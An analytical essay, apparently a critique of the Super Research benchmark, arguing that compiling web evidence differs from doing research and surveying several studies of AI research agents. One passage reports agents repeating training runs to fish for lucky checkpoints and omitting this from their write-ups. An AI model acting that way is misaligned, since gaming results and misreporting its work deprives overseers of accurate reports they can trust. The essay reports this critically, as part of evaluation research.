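The violation rate would also depend on which agents the study included. Large general models would probably produce few violations, since their developers train them for almost everything. Small specialists such as DR-Tulu2-4B are more likely to produce them. The researchers could also train one model only on tasks like the hard ones and measure its violation rate before and after. If the rate rose, the hard tasks would become a worse guide to everyday research as more developers trained for them.

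## Is gathering and combining evidence the same as doing research?

Suppose a town council wants to know how far an electric bus will run in winter. A deep research agent can find the manufacturer's figure, a lower one from an independent test and some reports from other towns, and then decide which to trust. A transport researcher might borrow a bus in January, drive it up the town's steepest route and measure the range. *Super Research* treats success on long web reports as a sign of "general research competence", but most people would expect that phrase to include making new measurements like this one.

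### What a web report covers

Research on the buses could involve at least six activities.

| Part of research | In the bus example | Does a web-report task cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Noticing that range on hills matters more than price | No, the test supplies the question |
| Forming a hypothesis | Guessing that heating the cabin uses more power than the hills do | Partly, since the agent must guess where to look |
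| Designing and running a test | Driving the route with the heating on and off | No |
| Interpreting the result | Deciding whether a 10 km difference is more than chance | Partly, using other people's results |
| Admitting failure | Reporting that the drive settled nothing | Hardly, since it earns little or no credit |
| Adding something new | Publishing a range that nobody had measured | Only as a new conclusion from existing pages |

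Any such list is somewhat arbitrary. Epoch AI's draft list for research at a leading AI company is much longer, with six categories and more than sixty tasks.

The companies themselves separate choosing a question from working on it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

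TASTE, from Anthropic, is one of the few tests of that judgment. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in 60% of cases, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The labels also reflect which proposals experts preferred, and these may not be the ones that would have worked.

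### A discovery missing from the answer key

Suppose an agent combines the gradients of the town's routes with published battery data and correctly works out a winter range of 150 km, a figure that no web page gives. Super Research's coverage score counts only findings in its research graph, so this result wouldn't raise the score. If the agent left out one of those findings to make room for the result, the score would fall.

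An agent can't earn credit on the exam for the discovery either, since even the experts who correct the questions can't add a finding that nobody has made yet. This limitation is reasonable in a test of how well agents cover existing evidence, but it is a much bigger problem if people use the scores to judge research ability.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) grades agents against conditions for success instead of a finished answer. Each of its 15 open problems comes from a scientist's idea for following up a published paper. The agent receives the paper with its code and data, and submits a new paper, the code for it and a log of what the agent ran. The scientist decides beforehand what a successful follow-up must achieve, and a separate rubric covers the integrity of the work.

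### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents can match a human discovery (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better method of post-training, the further training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

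The result is the share of the human improvement that the agent achieved:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

If the baseline scored 60 and SDPO 70, achieving 15% of SDPO's improvement would mean a score of 61.5. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous assessment. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

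Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky run would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. An LLM judge that read only the write-ups might well have rated both projects as successes.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the SDPO paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Fable 5 also failed in a separate run where it was given the paper's text. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 could nearly solve the task once it had the right documents, but in this test, models with the right document still had much of the work left to do.

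The test has only one task, though, and SDPO is an example of human research that succeeded. Many attempts to improve post-training presumably fail, and researchers rarely publish the failures. Nobody gave human researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions, so the 15% share doesn't show how the agents compare with a typical researcher.

### Answering the questions of unpublished papers

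Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other aimed to detect when the data given to a model for tables have shifted away from what is expected. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage, GPU time and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

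The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But they were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents had also done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments.

The agents struggled when their first ideas didn't work. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent building a detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector was possible, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

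This is probably the best evidence that gathering evidence and doing research are different abilities, because each agent did one well and the other badly within a single project, with the same model, field and scaffold throughout. But nobody scored the literature reviews separately, and the finished papers made limited use of them, citing 16 and 36 sources compared with 52 and 69 in the originals.

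The agents were at least honest about their failures. They dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, unlike in Epoch AI's test. But admitting that an idea had failed evidently didn't always lead the agents to a better one. The instructions may have contributed, since they required a paper and gave the agents no way to abandon the project.

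Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether the scaffold had caused the agent's mistakes, they repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own software. The new agent used a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial shifts, but it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

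### Choosing the next experiment

Agents do much better when somebody else has fixed the problem and the measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them on a single GPU. The team recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison. The main measure is

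compute multiplier = (GPU time the expert needed to reach a score) / (GPU time the model needed to reach it).

A model that needs 20 GPU-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how long the models took to reach them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Agents are therefore improving faster at reaching good results quickly than at reaching better results.

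Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the agents' submissions by how original they were. It labelled many as combinations of published techniques and some as modifications of them, but none as having a major component that was new to the literature. Prime Intellect, an AI company, likewise reports that agents searching for better training algorithms produced no fundamentally new method. The human submissions to TasteVal contained no invented components either, so the lack of invention may not reflect a limit on the agents' ability. Recombining known techniques may be the sensible strategy with 40 GPU-hours and a score to maximise.

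People still seemed better at judging whether a result was real. Those who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

TasteVal also gives agents a reliable measure of progress, which researchers often lack. When the team hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but we would expect a drop if deciding how to measure success is part of research.

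The newest models may be closing some of these gaps. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent gets a simulator of heat flow and one experiment on an unknown material, and can design four more experiments. Sometimes the simulator leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample, and the agent has to work out that the simulator is wrong. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did this reliably at their default settings.

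### Tasks of a few hours

OpenAI has also estimated how often coding agents finish its staff's research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

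The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model. The gap between the two task lengths in October was 11 points. A benchmark that makes research tasks longer may therefore miss much of what makes them hard for agents.

These are the company's own estimates, and they depend on which tasks its staff give to agents. If staff give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the figures understate the progress. Most of these tasks are steps within a project that a person has designed, so a 46% success rate doesn't mean agents complete 46% of research projects.

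### One ability or several?

GPT-5.6 Sol answers 90–92% of BrowseComp questions, depending on the set-up, but it achieved only 15% of the gain that humans did in Epoch AI's test of inventing training methods. Skill at finding evidence isn't enough to do this well.

In mathematics, by contrast, a model has produced new results on tasks that didn't test whether it could read hundreds of web pages and write a report. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People had chosen the problems, and the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

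Such contrasts suggest that gathering evidence and making discoveries are separate abilities, but they don't prove it, because the tasks differ in too many other ways. Inventing a training method may be harder than answering a BrowseComp question, so a single ability could explain both scores. Epoch AI also cut off internet access, so GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't use the skill that BrowseComp measures. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, while testing a training method takes many noisy experiments.

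The mathematics example is also an incomplete comparison, because OpenAI hasn't released the model and there seems to be no public BrowseComp score for it. The model may be excellent at web research too.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study patients with brain injuries. A patient who can read but can't do arithmetic might only show that arithmetic is harder. If another patient can do arithmetic but can't read, difficulty can't explain both cases. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

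For AI agents, the equivalent would be two systems that rank in opposite order on two tests. Suppose system A scores 90% on web research and 10% on research projects, while system B scores 60% and 40%. If one ability determined both scores, the system with more of it should lead on both tests. A repeated reversal would be good evidence of separate abilities if both systems used the same scaffold and were tested in the same fields.

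### Predicting research ability

Combining published evidence can produce a discovery. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, with thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Almost nobody had connected the two literatures. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A capable deep research agent might find many such links, but a grader using an answer key would credit only those the key's makers had already found.

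An agent that only gathers evidence can also help people who do the rest of the research, much as the agents in the CORE-Bench trial by Nadgir and colleagues roughly halved the time researchers needed to reproduce a result. But an agent's usefulness to researchers doesn't show that it can do research competently itself.

A better defence of Super Research's claim is that a test can predict an ability without resembling it. A university entrance exam is very different from three years of study, but it is useful if students who do well on it tend to get good degrees. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts an outcome people care about. To measure it, researchers would score a group of systems on long web reports, give the same systems new research projects, have experts grade the results, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

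Suppose the correlation came out at 0.8. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the system with the better report score would also be the better researcher in about 80% of pairs. That would make the benchmark quite useful. But the true correlation could be very different if the study covered only a few systems. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

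which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n systems, and then convert the ends of the interval back.

| Number of systems | 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Super Research tested 12 systems, so even a correlation of 0.8 would leave a lot of doubt. The calculation also treats the systems as independent, but several versions of one company's model are not independent.

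The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. If the report scores were half as spread out, with the same underlying relationship and the same errors, the correlation would drop from 0.8 to about 0.55. A test that predicts research ability well across all systems can therefore predict it poorly among the leading ones, whose scores are closer together.

Grading the research would also add noise. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the variation in scores was subjective. If the same were true of the agents' research scores, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.57. Grading several projects per system would reduce the noise.

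Nobody seems to have run such a study for Super Research. The nearest evidence comes from TasteVal, whose compute multiplier closely follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. Two fitted lines, one before December 2025 and one after, account for 95% of the variation in the multiplier. This suggests that tests of other skills can predict part of research ability. But a model's release date accounts for 96%, so the index may not help much to identify the better researcher among models released in the same month.

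A benchmark of long reports would also have to improve on the predictions from that cheaper general index. Suppose report scores correlate with research results at 0.80, index scores correlate with them at 0.85, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.90. Among systems with the same index score, the correlation between report scores and research results would then be only about 0.15. The report benchmark would predict research results well on its own, but someone who already knew the index score would learn little from it.

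A convincing study would therefore need perhaps 30 systems from several developers, all released within a few months of one another. If the authors reviewed ten papers from each system, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues, the study would need 300 reviews, each taking an expert days. TasteVal scores its tasks automatically, but it doesn't test how well a system chooses the question. Running 30 systems six times on each of its eight tasks would cost roughly $400,000 if every attempt cost as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5.
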